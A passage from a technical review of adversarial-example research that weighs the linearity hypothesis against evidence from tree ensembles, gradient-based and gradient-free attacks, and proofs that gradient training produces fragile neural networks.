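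The attack path crossed many borders between the network's linear regions, usually more than the random path did, so the network was not linear over the whole attack. In one comparison on normally trained image classifiers, the median ratio of attack-path crossings to random-path crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. For about a quarter of the images, the attack path crossed no more borders than the random path.

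Counting borders is a crude test, because the slope may barely change at most of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and also tested a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the gradient only has to stay reasonably constant. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the path and found an average error of more than 250%. They conclude that a linear approximation is poor in these regions.

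This is the most direct evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't quite conclusive. An image has thousands of pixels, and the gradient can change a great deal in directions that don't affect the attack. The score could still fall almost linearly along the attack direction, which would be enough for the hypothesis to hold. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the class scores of a maxout network along such a direction and found long, nearly straight stretches, though only for one image. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes a compromise proposed by Luo and colleagues, in which networks behave linearly in some regions of the input space and non-linearly in others.

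Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that networks need only be roughly linear at the scale of the attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues approximate the rise in a network's error as ε times the dual norm of its gradient, which is the formula for linear classifiers applied locally. The approximation is exact only for infinitely small changes, and curvature could make it inaccurate for larger ones, but in their experiments it closely matched the measured damage. Networks with larger average gradients were also consistently more vulnerable. Penalising large gradients during training protected networks even against multi-step attacks, which are not limited to the original gradient.

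Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a proof for convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition, with random weights. It has three ingredients:

1. With high probability, the network's output is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient at the input has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

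The slope along a path that follows the gradient therefore never falls below 2C/3. Over a distance of 2a/C, the output moves by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign flips. Daniely and Mehalel show with a more technical argument that one gradient step is enough. For typical inputs, the L2 change needed is of the order of the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input features. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 features, √d is about 55.

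The gradient in this proof is approximately constant, which is what the defenders' reply requires. But the networks are untrained, so they have no correct predictions for an attacker to change, and training may not preserve the three conditions. The proof also requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result extends to it.

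Multi-step attacks are another problem for the hypothesis. If a network were exactly linear within the budget, the gradient would have the same direction after the first step, and repeating the step would gain nothing. In practice, multi-step attacks beat one-step attacks, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites this as a sign that local non-linearity is a critical factor. How critical it is depends on how many images one step fails to fool. On Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network, one step fooled 89.4% of the test images, so a perfect attack with the same budget could add at most 10.6 percentage points.

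### More linear networks can be more robust

If networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, making them less linear should make them more robust, but several results suggest the opposite. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than normally trained ones, so by this measure they were more linear.

Some training methods even enforce linearity to make networks more robust. A network trained on one-step adversarial examples sometimes becomes robust to those but stays vulnerable to stronger attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes a remedy that Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their method picks two random points close to a training image and a third on the line between them, then penalises the network if its error at the third point differs from a linear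 interpolation of its errors at the other two. According to *SORA*, this reduces catastrophic overfitting even with large attack budgets and long training.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the shape of the boundaries in networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Starting from each of 100 correctly classified test images, the researchers searched for the shortest change that flipped the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and was usually similar in directions between the ones they had found. Adversarial examples therefore lie in broad, continuous regions around an image, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, rather than in isolated pockets.

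The curvature measurements fit the hypothesis less well. The boundary was more curved where it separated a test image from an adversarial example than where it separated two test images. It also curved more in the directions of the attacks than in random directions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, so the more vulnerable networks had the more curved boundaries.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that certain alterations to training images make networks behave more linearly, and it measures linearity by how much accuracy a network loses under the fast gradient sign method. But that measure only works if more linear networks are easier to fool, so the result can't be evidence for the hypothesis. A network could also lose more accuracy because its score changes faster with the input, without being any more linear.

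The dual-norm formula separates these two properties. Suppose two linear classifiers both give an image a score of 5, one with 784 weights of size 0.1 and the other with 784 weights of size 0.01. The L-infinity distance to the decision boundary is 0.064 for the first and 0.64 for the second, because the distance depends on how steep the score is relative to its size. Linearity lets us predict the effect of a step from the gradient, but it doesn't make the step more damaging. A nearly linear network with a gentle slope can therefore be robust, and a very curved one can be fragile if its score falls steeply.

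Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network, unlike a linear model, can at least represent a robust function, one that is constant near each training point but still gives different points different outputs. Tree ensembles are constant around almost every input, though often only within a tiny box, and small changes still flip their predictions.

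## What the tree results refute, and whether a sum of steps acts like a linear model

An early version of the paper by Kantchelian and colleagues reports that boosted trees are even easier to fool than neural networks "despite their extreme non-linearity". The same passage summarises Goodfellow and colleagues as claiming that evasion is possible *only* because networks behave too linearly. The word "only" matters because tree ensembles refute some versions of the linearity hypothesis but not others.

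The counterexample has two premises:

1. A tree ensemble has no linear behaviour for an attacker to exploit, because its score is flat inside every box.
2. Ordinary forests and boosted trees still have adversarial examples very close to inputs that they classify correctly.

If both are true, a model can have adversarial examples without behaving linearly.

The linear account can't explain the attacks on trees even if one objects to the first premise that a flat function is technically linear, with a slope of zero. A zero slope makes w·η zero for every change η, so the account predicts that no attack can succeed. The attacks on trees succeed because of the jumps at the borders between boxes.

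The second premise depends on exact distances, such as the average of 0.011 for the ten-digit model. The digit comparison couldn't establish that trees are easier to fool than networks, but the premise doesn't require this.

A model doesn't need many features to be vulnerable either. Chen and colleagues trained a boosted model on cod-rna, a dataset for detecting non-coding RNA that has eight features. The model was 96.5% accurate, but the exact minimum L-infinity change needed to fool it averaged 0.034. On the same dataset, Andriushchenko and Hein found that allowing changes of up to 0.025 per feature raised the error of ordinary boosted stumps from 4.7% to 42.8%. With only eight features, a model has few tiny effects to add up. But as with the other tabular datasets, a change of 0.025 may not be small for a typical input.

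### What survives of the linearity hypothesis

The tree results don't refute the claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is *sufficient* for adversarial examples, because a counterexample has to be a linear model that resists attack, like Tanay and Griffin's SVM.

Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linearity is the primary cause of adversarial examples in neural networks is harder to assess, because trees are not neural networks. Linearity could also be the primary cause without being the only one, just as smoking is the main cause of lung cancer even though some people who have never smoked get the disease.

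The tree results count against this claim only if trees and networks are vulnerable for the same reason. If they are, the reason can't be linearity, because trees aren't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues gave some support to this kind of argument when they preferred their linearity hypothesis to explanations based on the non-linearity of deep networks, partly because it also explains why softmax regression, a linear model, is vulnerable. By that standard, an explanation that also covers trees would be better. But this is a weak consideration, since different models can fail for different reasons. The tree results don't restore the non-linearity explanation either, because linear classifiers also have adversarial examples.

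Distances measured on trees also can't test the claim about transfer, because each distance involves only one model.

The tree results count more strongly against some of Goodfellow and colleagues' broader statements. In their closing summary, they attribute adversarial examples to models being too linear rather than too non-linear, and they don't restrict this claim to networks. They also suggest that switching to a non-linear model family, such as RBF networks, can make a classifier less vulnerable. Tree ensembles are a counterexample to the unrestricted claim. They also show that non-linearity alone doesn't protect a model, since the boosted trees in the digit comparison were easier to fool than either linear classifier. If RBF networks do resist attack, the reason must be more specific than non-linearity, perhaps that their scores fall with distance from the stored centres.

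### Damage that adds up feature by feature

Goodfellow and colleagues did not discuss trees, but a defender of their hypothesis could reply that trees share the part of linearity that matters. The derivation for linear classifiers relies on the effects of changing different features adding up, and on each effect being proportional to the size of the change. Trees lack proportionality, but an ensemble still sums the outputs of its trees, so many small effects might add up to a large one.

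Boosted stumps are the best place to test this reply, because each stump depends on one feature. Grouping the stumps by feature turns the score into a sum of functions of single features, which makes the ensemble an additive model:

F(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Each function g is a step function that changes value at its feature's thresholds. To find the worst L-infinity change for each feature, Andriushchenko and Hein sort the thresholds the perturbation can reach, add up the stumps' outputs on each step, and pick the most damaging step.

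Write Dₖ(ε) for the largest drop in the correct class's score that the attacker can cause by moving feature k by at most ε. An attack can then wipe out the model's margin exactly when

D₁(ε) + D₂(ε) + … + Dₙ(ε) ≥ the score for the correct class.

The only values of ε that matter are the finitely many distances from the input to the thresholds. Andriushchenko and Hein check these in increasing order, and the first one at which the label can flip is the exact adversarial distance.

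The comparison with linear classifiers is not in the paper, but it follows directly from the inequality. For a linear classifier, Dₖ(ε) is ε times the absolute weight of feature k, and the inequality becomes the dual-norm formula. The damage adds up across features in the same way in both models. But in a linear classifier the damage from one feature grows in proportion to ε, while in a stump ensemble it stays at zero until the feature can reach a harmful threshold, and then jumps.

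### One hundred stumps

A made-up model for 100-pixel images shows how much this difference matters. Each pixel has a stump that contributes −0.1 if the pixel is at or below a threshold and +0.1 if above. An all-black image gets a score of −10. Each threshold an attacker crosses raises the score by 0.2, so 50 crossings bring it to zero and the 51st flips the label.

Now compare three versions: stumps with every threshold at 0.01, stumps with every threshold at 0.5, and a linear classifier that gives each pixel a weight of 0.2 and subtracts 10 from the total. All three give the same score to every image made up only of black and white pixels. For the all-black image, an attack has to just exceed these distances:

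| Model | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Pixels changed (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps, thresholds at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 51 |
| Stumps, thresholds at 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 25.5 | 51 |
| Linear classifier | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 51 |

All three models give the same outputs on pure black-and-white images, but one of them is 50 times easier to fool in the L-infinity norm. All three add up the effects of 100 pixels, so addition can't explain the difference. Addition lets the effects of small pixel changes accumulate, and the position of the thresholds determines how large those changes must be to fool the model.

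Accumulation does explain why combining many weak votes gives so little protection. Each pixel can shift the score by only 0.2 out of 10, but an L-infinity attacker can cross all the thresholds at once with a perturbation no larger than it takes to cross one. Something similar may happen when several networks vote. When Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks and attacked the whole group with a perturbation of 0.25, the error rate was 91.1%, about the same as for their single maxout network.

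However, accumulation doesn't reduce the L-infinity distance in this example. A single stump with its threshold at 0.01 has the same distance as the hundred stumps, and so would a thousand, because adding stumps increases the original score as fast as the change caused by the perturbation. Tanay and Griffin made the same objection about linear classifiers.

The models also respond differently to random noise. Suppose every pixel of the all-black image has a 50% chance of brightening by 0.02. The linear classifier's score rises by about 0.2, a fiftieth of what it takes to flip the label. The label from the stumps with thresholds at 0.01 flips about 46% of the time, because the noise crosses about half of the thresholds. Unlike the linear models in Goodfellow and colleagues' account, this stump ensemble is vulnerable to random noise as well as adversarial perturbations. Trained ensembles, whose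 thresholds vary, needn't be as sensitive to noise.

The reply therefore preserves less of the linearity explanation than it seems to, because it keeps addition but not proportionality. It also needs a separate explanation of why thresholds would lie so close to the data, as they do in the ordinary boosted digit models that Andriushchenko and Hein inspected.

### Attacks that change few pixels

Other norms provide a stricter test, because every feature the attacker changes adds to the distance. Fooling Kantchelian and colleagues' boosted model took a median of 8 changed pixels under L0, and they describe the L1 and L2 changes that fooled it as negligible. An attacker would have to switch at least 50 pixels to fool the linear classifier with 784 equal weights.

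A defender of the linearity explanation could answer that boosted trees resemble a linear classifier that weights only a few pixels, like Kantchelian and colleagues' logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

Combining numbers from two papers gives an argument against this, though it appears in neither paper. Suppose a linear classifier labels a pure black-and-white image correctly. The smallest attack in the L1 norm starts with the most heavily weighted pixel that can move in the harmful direction, switches it completely, and continues in order of weight until the label flips. The smallest attack in the L0 norm uses the same pixels. If flipping the label takes eight pixels, seven complete switches are not enough, so the L1 distance is more than 7.

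An attacker must change eight pixels to fool the boosted model on a typical image, but Chen and colleagues measured an average L1 distance of only 0.721 for a model with the same task, number of trees, depth and step size. If fooling their model also takes about eight pixels, the smallest L1 attack changes each of them by an average of at most 0.09. A linear classifier could match either the pixel count or the L1 distance but could hardly match both, because at an L1 distance of 0.721, changing a single pixel would typically fool it.

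The argument is approximate because MNIST images have some grey pixels, although Goodfellow and colleagues call the images "essentially binary", and because it compares a median from one model with an average from another. These problems are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. So the damage in boosted trees does accumulate across several pixels, as the defender says, but a tiny change in each pixel has a disproportionately large effect, and changing the pixel further may add nothing.

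Sums of steps and linear models also differ in how hard it is to find the best attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, extended the feature-by-feature method to other norms. In the L0 norm, the best attack is easy to find. The attacker ranks the features by the most damage each can do, then changes the ones at the top to their most damaging values. In the L1 and L2 norms, the more the attacker changes one feature, the less they can change the others.

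This makes the search a knapsack problem, which means picking the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Suppose a model's score is 5.5 and the attacker can change the input by at most 0.4 in L1 distance. Crossing one threshold takes a change of 0.3 and removes 5 points, and crossing either of two others takes 0.2 and removes 3 points. The first threshold removes the most points per unit of change, but the remaining 0.1 is too little to cross another, so the label stays the same. Crossing the other two removes 6 points and flips the label. A linear classifier doesn't pose this problem, because the attacker can put the whole L1 change into the feature with the largest weight, as far as its range allows. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem for stumps is NP-complete in both the L1 and L2 norms, by turning any knapsack problem into a stump ensemble. Each item becomes a stump.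 The item's weight sets the distance to the threshold, and its value sets how much crossing it lowers the score.

Experiments on boosted stumps also show that thresholds and votes are separate sources of error. Andriushchenko and Hein's robust training reduced the robust test error on 2s and 6s from 99.9% to about 9%, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Wang and colleagues used the same method to train ensembles of 20 stumps, then let the attacker change a single pixel by any amount. The robust test error was 26.4% for 2s and 6s, 16.4% for sandals and sneakers, and 4.5% for 1s and 5s. Robust training had made small changes less effective, but some pixels still had enough influence to decide the label. This is less surprising with only 20 stumps than it would be with hundreds.

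Kantchelian and colleagues saw the reverse when they retrained their boosted trees on adversarial examples that changed up to ten pixels. The L0 distance rose, but the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances fell well below those of the original model. That could happen if retraining spread the votes over more pixels and left the thresholds close to the pixels' values, as in the 100-stump model with thresholds at 0.01.

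### Trees with little to add up

Single trees are a more direct problem for the additive reply, because they are vulnerable without being sums of trees. Dividing the L1 distance by the L-infinity distance measures how much an attacker gains by spreading a change over several features. The ratio is 1 if the best attack in both norms changes a single feature, and it equals the number of features for a linear classifier with equal weights. The tree distances in this table are Chen and colleagues' exact averages for normally trained models, so the ratios are only a rough guide to individual inputs.

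| Model and data | Features | L-infinity | L1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, diabetes | 8 | 0.060 | 0.075 | 1.3 |
| Single tree, ionosphere | 34 | 0.096 | 0.127 | 1.3 |
| Boosted trees, diabetes | 8 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 1.7 |
| Boosted trees, cod-rna | 8 | 0.034 | 0.059 | 1.7 |
| Boosted trees, ijcnn1 | 22 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 1.6 |
| Boosted trees, MNIST 2 versus 6 | 784 | 0.064 | 0.721 | 11 |
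| Linear classifier with equal weights | 784 | 0.064 | 50 | 784 |

On the tabular datasets, spreading the change across many features gains the attacker less than a factor of two, even against boosted models with up to 80 trees. Accumulation across features therefore can't be the main reason these models are easy to fool. It matters more for the digits, where the factor is 11, but that is still far below the linear classifier's 784.

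In the boosted models, damage could still add up across trees, since many trees can use the same feature. A tree with several splits is not additive in its features, because one feature's effect can depend on another's value. Andriushchenko and Hein can add up each tree's worst output within the budget, but the total may be too pessimistic because the trees may reach their worst outputs under different perturbations.

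In practice, such conflicts protected few inputs. For ordinary boosted trees of depth 4, the pessimistic total overstated the exact robust test error by 0.1 to 10.4 percentage points across eight datasets. On the diabetes dataset, it gave 61.7% instead of 55.2%. An attacker can often worsen the outputs of many trees at once, so the additive reply is partly right about these ensembles.

Stumps only add up separate effects of single features, so they should be the easiest to fool if that were what made trees fragile. Andriushchenko and Hein's results for normally trained models don't show this pattern. The table gives the exact robust test error at each depth, with the ordinary test error in brackets.

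| Data (L-infinity budget) | Stumps | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer (0.3) | 98.5% (2.9%) | 81.0% (1.5%) | 81.0% (0.7%) | 84.7% (0.7%) |
| diabetes (0.05) | 54.5% (24.7%) | 44.8% (22.7%) | 55.2% (22.7%) | 83.1% (22.1%) |
| cod-rna (0.025) | 42.8% (4.7%) | 37.0% (3.9%) | 41.6% (3.4%) | 49.0% (3.2%) |
| MNIST 1 versus 5 (0.3) | 85.4% (0.5%) | 88.5% (0.1%) | 90.7% (0.1%) | 92.6% (0.4%) |
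| 100 km/h versus roadworks signs (8/255) | 9.9% (1.1%) | 13.4% (5.1%) | 6.0% (0.9%) | 19.7% (8.7%) |
| 30 versus 70 km/h signs (8/255) | 53.7% (11.3%) | 29.4% (17.0%) | 31.4% (14.2%) | 40.0% (15.4%) |

Robust test error is highest for stumps on two of the six datasets and for trees of depth 8 on the other four. On diabetes, the stumps and the deepest trees make similar numbers of errors without an attack, but an attacker can add errors on about 61% of patients with the deepest trees and about 30% with the stumps. On the 30 and 70 km/h signs, the stumps are the most accurate models without an attack but the least accurate under attack.

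The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because Andriushchenko and Hein allowed up to 300 stumps but only 75 trees of depth 8, and chose the exact number separately for each model. The deeper trees could also be more fragile on some datasets because they make more splits, which gives an attacker more thresholds to exploit.

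## Explanations based on input gradients and gradient training

Researchers use gradients to find adversarial examples and use the size of a gradient to measure how sensitive a model is to small changes. They also train neural networks with gradients, and several proofs show that this training makes some networks fragile. When a gradient attack fails on a tree ensemble, it only shows a weakness of the attack. A zero gradient in a fragile model is a bigger problem for gradient explanations, because the gradient then doesn't measure the model's fragility.

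### Gradient attacks on trees

An attack that can't compute a gradient can still estimate one by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) tested one such attack, ZOO, on forests and XGBoost models that detect phishing sites and malicious network traffic. ZOO changes one feature by a small step, records how much the model's loss changes, and repeats this for the other features. It then moves each feature in the direction that seemed to raise the loss. If no step crosses a threshold, all the recorded changes are zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Rajhans and Khawarey compared ZOO with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

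They summarise the results with a robustness index, the average accuracy under attack over all budgets from zero to a maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

They used L-infinity budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature and approximated the integral from ten values of ε. All the models were at least 96.4% accurate without an attack.

| Dataset | Features | XGBoost, ZOO | XGBoost, Square | Forest, ZOO | Forest, Square |
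|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (web addresses and pages) | 48 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusions) | 43 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (traffic from connected devices) | 10 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 83 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.654 | 0.492 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under ZOO is almost equal to its accuracy without an attack (98.1%), so ZOO achieved practically nothing. Square Attack fooled the same model easily. When attacks that rely on gradients fail although adversarial examples exist nearby, researchers call it gradient masking. The gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was similar on all four datasets and across five random seeds. ZOO had more effect on UNSW-NB15, where some of its steps must have crossed thresholds. Rajhans and Khawarey's results give XGBoost an index of 0.886 there,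 although they write in their discussion that it was 0.97 to 0.99 on every dataset.

ZOO's failure was not due to too few queries or steps. It used 980 queries per phishing record at each budget, while Square Attack used 150. Raising the number of ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 did not change XGBoost's index on the phishing data.

Rajhans and Khawarey attribute ZOO's greater success against the forests to smoother decision boundaries. A forest's output is constant inside each box, just like a boosted model's, so "smoother" can only mean that its jumps are smaller and closer together. The forests in this experiment had deeper trees than the XGBoost models, with depth limits of 12 versus 6 on two datasets and 8 versus 5 on the others. ZOO may have worked better against them because more thresholds were within reach of its small steps.

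A masked gradient can be misleading about the effect of retraining. When Rajhans and Khawarey added examples from Square Attack to the phishing training data, XGBoost's index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. Anyone who tested only with ZOO would have concluded that retraining made the model slightly worse.

The index doesn't show how small the successful changes were. An index of 0.36 could come from a model whose accuracy stays at 98% up to a budget of 0.11 and then drops to zero, or from one whose accuracy falls steadily to zero at 0.22. The attacks could also give a yes-or-no feature a value in between, which no real web page would have. So these results are better evidence about the choice of attack than about the danger to a working phishing detector.

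### Turning the splits into slopes

Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, make gradient attacks work on trees by attacking a smoothed copy of the model. They replace each yes-or-no split with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1. An input then goes partly down both branches. The share that takes the branch above a threshold v on feature j is

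sigmoid((x_j − v) / (τσ_j)),

where σ_j is the feature's standard deviation and τ, the temperature, sets the width of the slope. Each leaf's value counts in proportion to the product of the shares along its path, and the smoothed score is the sum over all leaves and trees.

In the two-tree model from the start of the report, the input at (0.2, 0.5) has a true gradient of zero. With a width τσ of 0.05 for both features, the smoothed gradient there is 6.3 for x1 and 3.1 for x2. It is larger for x1 because crossing the x1 threshold, which flips the label, changes the score by 3, while crossing the x2 threshold changes it by 1.5. These gradients depend heavily on the width. At 0.005, the gradient for x1 shrinks to about 0.000001, which is again too small for the attack to make progress. At 1, if x2 stays fixed, the smoothed label flips only when x1 reaches about 0.69, although the real label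 flips at 0.3.

Castiglione and colleagues saw the same trade-off in trained models. They chose the temperature by trying several values, and the best was between about 0.03 and 0.1 on their three datasets. A temperature of 1 worked poorly on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. Even with the chosen temperature, the smoothed score still had flat stretches, and adding random noise to the steps helped the attack get past them.

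The next table gives the accuracy of their XGBoost models under several attacks. NES estimates a gradient from random samples around the input, and GenAttack is a genetic algorithm that uses no gradient.

| Dataset | No attack | Random changes | Smoothed gradient | NES | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 75.3% | 72.9% | 42.3% | 41.5% | 25.4% |
| Adult Salary | 85.3% | 44.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
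| Breast Cancer | 96.0% | 84.5% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 7.4% |

The smoothed gradient is clearly useful, but on German Credit it missed many adversarial examples that GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, found. It is much faster, taking 0.33 seconds on that dataset compared with about 90 seconds for GenAttack. The generous budget let every feature move by up to 20 percentile points, so a median value could move to anywhere between the 30th and 70th percentiles. On Adult Salary, random changes within this budget were enough to cut accuracy almost in half.

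NES did about as well as the smoothed gradient without access to the model's internals. Its random samples were probably spread widely enough to land on both sides of nearby thresholds, which ZOO's small steps on XGBoost mostly failed to do. So a gradient estimated over a large enough distance can guide an attack on trees.

### Gradient size as a measure of sensitivity

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues estimate the damage to a network as ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient, and they use this estimate to explain why larger images make networks easier to fool.

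If the loss has a slope of typical size g with respect to each of n pixels, an L-infinity attack that moves every pixel by ε raises the loss by about ε·g·n. The L2 norm gives the same result, since the attack has L2 size ε√n, the gradient has L2 length g√n, and their product is ε·g·n. A network therefore stays equally robust as images grow only if g shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. With the usual random starting weights, g shrinks only as 1/√n, so the attack's effect on the loss grows as √n.

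Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend this to deep networks by counting the paths of connections from each pixel to the output. A pixel affects the output along every path, and its effect along one path is the product of the weights on that path. A wider layer adds more paths, but engineers give its outgoing connections smaller starting weights, and the two effects cancel. So the size of the gradient depends on the number of inputs and hardly at all on the architecture.

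The proof assumes that the weights have an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of connections into the neuron. It also assumes that weights in different layers are independent, that weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated, and that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. The neurons must also form layers that no chain crosses twice. Training breaks some of these assumptions, so the evidence for trained networks comes from experiments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The largest images give the network 64 times as many inputs, so the theory predicts gradients 8 times as large in the L1 norm. In networks with little regularisation, the gradients grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability grew with them.

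Tree ensembles have no random starting weights and no layers, so the scaling argument doesn't apply to them. The formula for the damage keeps only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. That term is zero for a tree ensemble, so the formula wrongly gives zero damage at any budget.

The gradient can't rank tree models by robustness either. The two ensembles of 100 stumps, with thresholds at 0.01 and 0.5, both have a gradient of zero at the all-black image, but the first can be fooled by a perturbation one-fiftieth the size. The steepest slope anywhere in the input space doesn't distinguish them, because both models have jumps, which count as infinite slopes.

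Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a differentiable classifier and may not explain models with masked gradients. They argue that an explanation for differentiable networks still matters for these models, because Athalye and colleagues used differentiable approximations to defeat the leading defences based on masked gradients.

The smoothed trees give this reply some support, since attacks on a differentiable copy do carry over to the original. But the copy's gradient depends on the temperature, which sets the smoothing width. In the two-tree model, the gradient fell from 6.3 to about 0.000001 when the width shrank from 0.05 to 0.005, while the original model and its adversarial distance stayed the same. A large gradient in the copy therefore can't be what makes the original fragile. It reflects the positions of the thresholds, the sizes of the jumps, and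 the amount of smoothing the attacker chose.

### Measuring the slope over the whole attack

A defender of the gradient account could replace the local derivative with the average slope over the attack distance. For an input x and a budget ε, let S(ε) be the furthest that any perturbation of size ε or less can move the score toward the other label, divided by ε. The label can flip once ε·S(ε) reaches the absolute value of the score at x.

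For the linear classifier with 784 weights of 0.1, S(ε) is 78.4 at every budget, which is the dual norm of its weights. In the two-tree model, the L-infinity version of S(ε) is 0 at a budget of 0.05. At 0.1, the input can cross both thresholds and the score can rise by 4.5, so S(ε) is 45. At 0.2, S(ε) falls to 22.5 because the budget has doubled but there are no more thresholds to cross.

This version fits the trees, but mostly because it restates the vulnerability. Calculating S(0.1) requires finding the most damaging change of size 0.1, which already shows whether the label flips. The condition holds for every classifier with a score, whatever makes it fragile. The ordinary gradient is more informative when it works, because a measurement at the input itself predicts what will happen some distance away. In a tree ensemble, a measurement at 0.05 does not predict the jump at 0.1.

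A finite difference can still be informative if it predicts something that nobody measured directly. For boosted stumps, the sum of each feature's separate worst effect over the distance ε exactly predicts the effect of an L-infinity attack, because the model is additive. This prediction can fail for deeper trees. If a harmful leaf requires both x1 > 0.3 and x2 > 0.6, changing either feature alone may do nothing, and the separate measurements would miss the attack.

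### Proofs that gradient training chooses fragile networks

Many networks can fit the same training data, and some are much more robust than others. Fragility could therefore come from the implicit bias of gradient training, which is its tendency to produce some of these networks rather than others. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this happens in a simple setting, where two-layer ReLU networks are trained with gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

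Their example has d inputs, and in each one a single feature equals √d and the rest are zero. With d = 784, that feature equals 28. Half of the inputs are positive and half negative. Two networks, each with one neuron per input, both give every input a score of exactly 1 or −1:

- In the first, each neuron starts to respond when its feature exceeds 14. Flipping a label takes an L2 change of at least 14.
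- In the second, each neuron responds as soon as its feature exceeds zero. Raising the 392 features of the other class by only 0.14 each moves the score from 1 to −1, and the L2 size of this change is 2.8.

The second network is much easier to fool, but it has smaller weights and biases, and training with the logistic or exponential loss favours small weights in a specific sense. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, but their relative sizes settle down. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that, up to an overall scale, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its own label.

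Vardi and colleagues proved that every network meeting these conditions misclassifies any training example after an L2 change of order √(d/m), if the m training examples are nearly orthogonal and both classes are well represented. Yet a network exists that resists changes of order √d. The same change, with its sign reversed for the other class, flips the prediction for every training example in every network that training could converge to.

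The theorem covers only training examples and requires more features than examples. With 784 features and exactly orthogonal inputs, it applies to at most 261 examples, so the case with 784 inputs only illustrates the idea. In experiments with random data, however, small changes flipped almost all training labels even when there were many more examples than features. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

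Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new test inputs and much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label, and the cluster centres are nearly at right angles to each other. Training leads to networks that classify new inputs correctly but can be fooled by a change of order √(d/k). The data don't force this fragility, because a network that resists changes of order √d exists. For tight clusters, Frei and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is also robust to changes of order √d.

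These proofs are compatible with a limited form of the linearity hypothesis. The fragile network responds to all the cluster directions at once, much like a linear classifier that adds them up. An attacker can change an input along all of them together. The robust network responds to only one direction near any input. Gradient training would then explain why a network capable of the robust solution ends up with a nearly linear one.

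Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Feature Averaging* that ordinary gradient descent reaches a fragile solution in a finite number of steps, with each neuron close to a multiple of the average of its class's cluster centres. Their proof requires small starting weights and a number of features that grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. They also proved that training finds a robust solution when the network is given a separate label for each cluster. In experiments, they trained deeper networks to sort digits into odd and even, and CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups. Networks that had learned all ten original labels were harder to fool on the two-way task.

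Changing the neurons may also help. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version that responds less to inputs at a wide angle to its weights. When the data form K clusters whose centres have length 1, an L2 change of about 1/√K (0.1 for 100 clusters) can alter the averaging ReLU network's prediction. The polynomial network tolerates changes of up to about 0.71, however many clusters there are. Min and Vidal proved these distances for two idealised classifiers but only conjectured that training finds those classifiers. Li and colleagues have since proved the conjecture for the ReLU network in a similar setting.

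Training can also approach a robust solution too slowly to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two neurons and one input, trained on two examples, −1 and 1. Gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, which is at 0. But for almost every starting point that classifies both examples correctly, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

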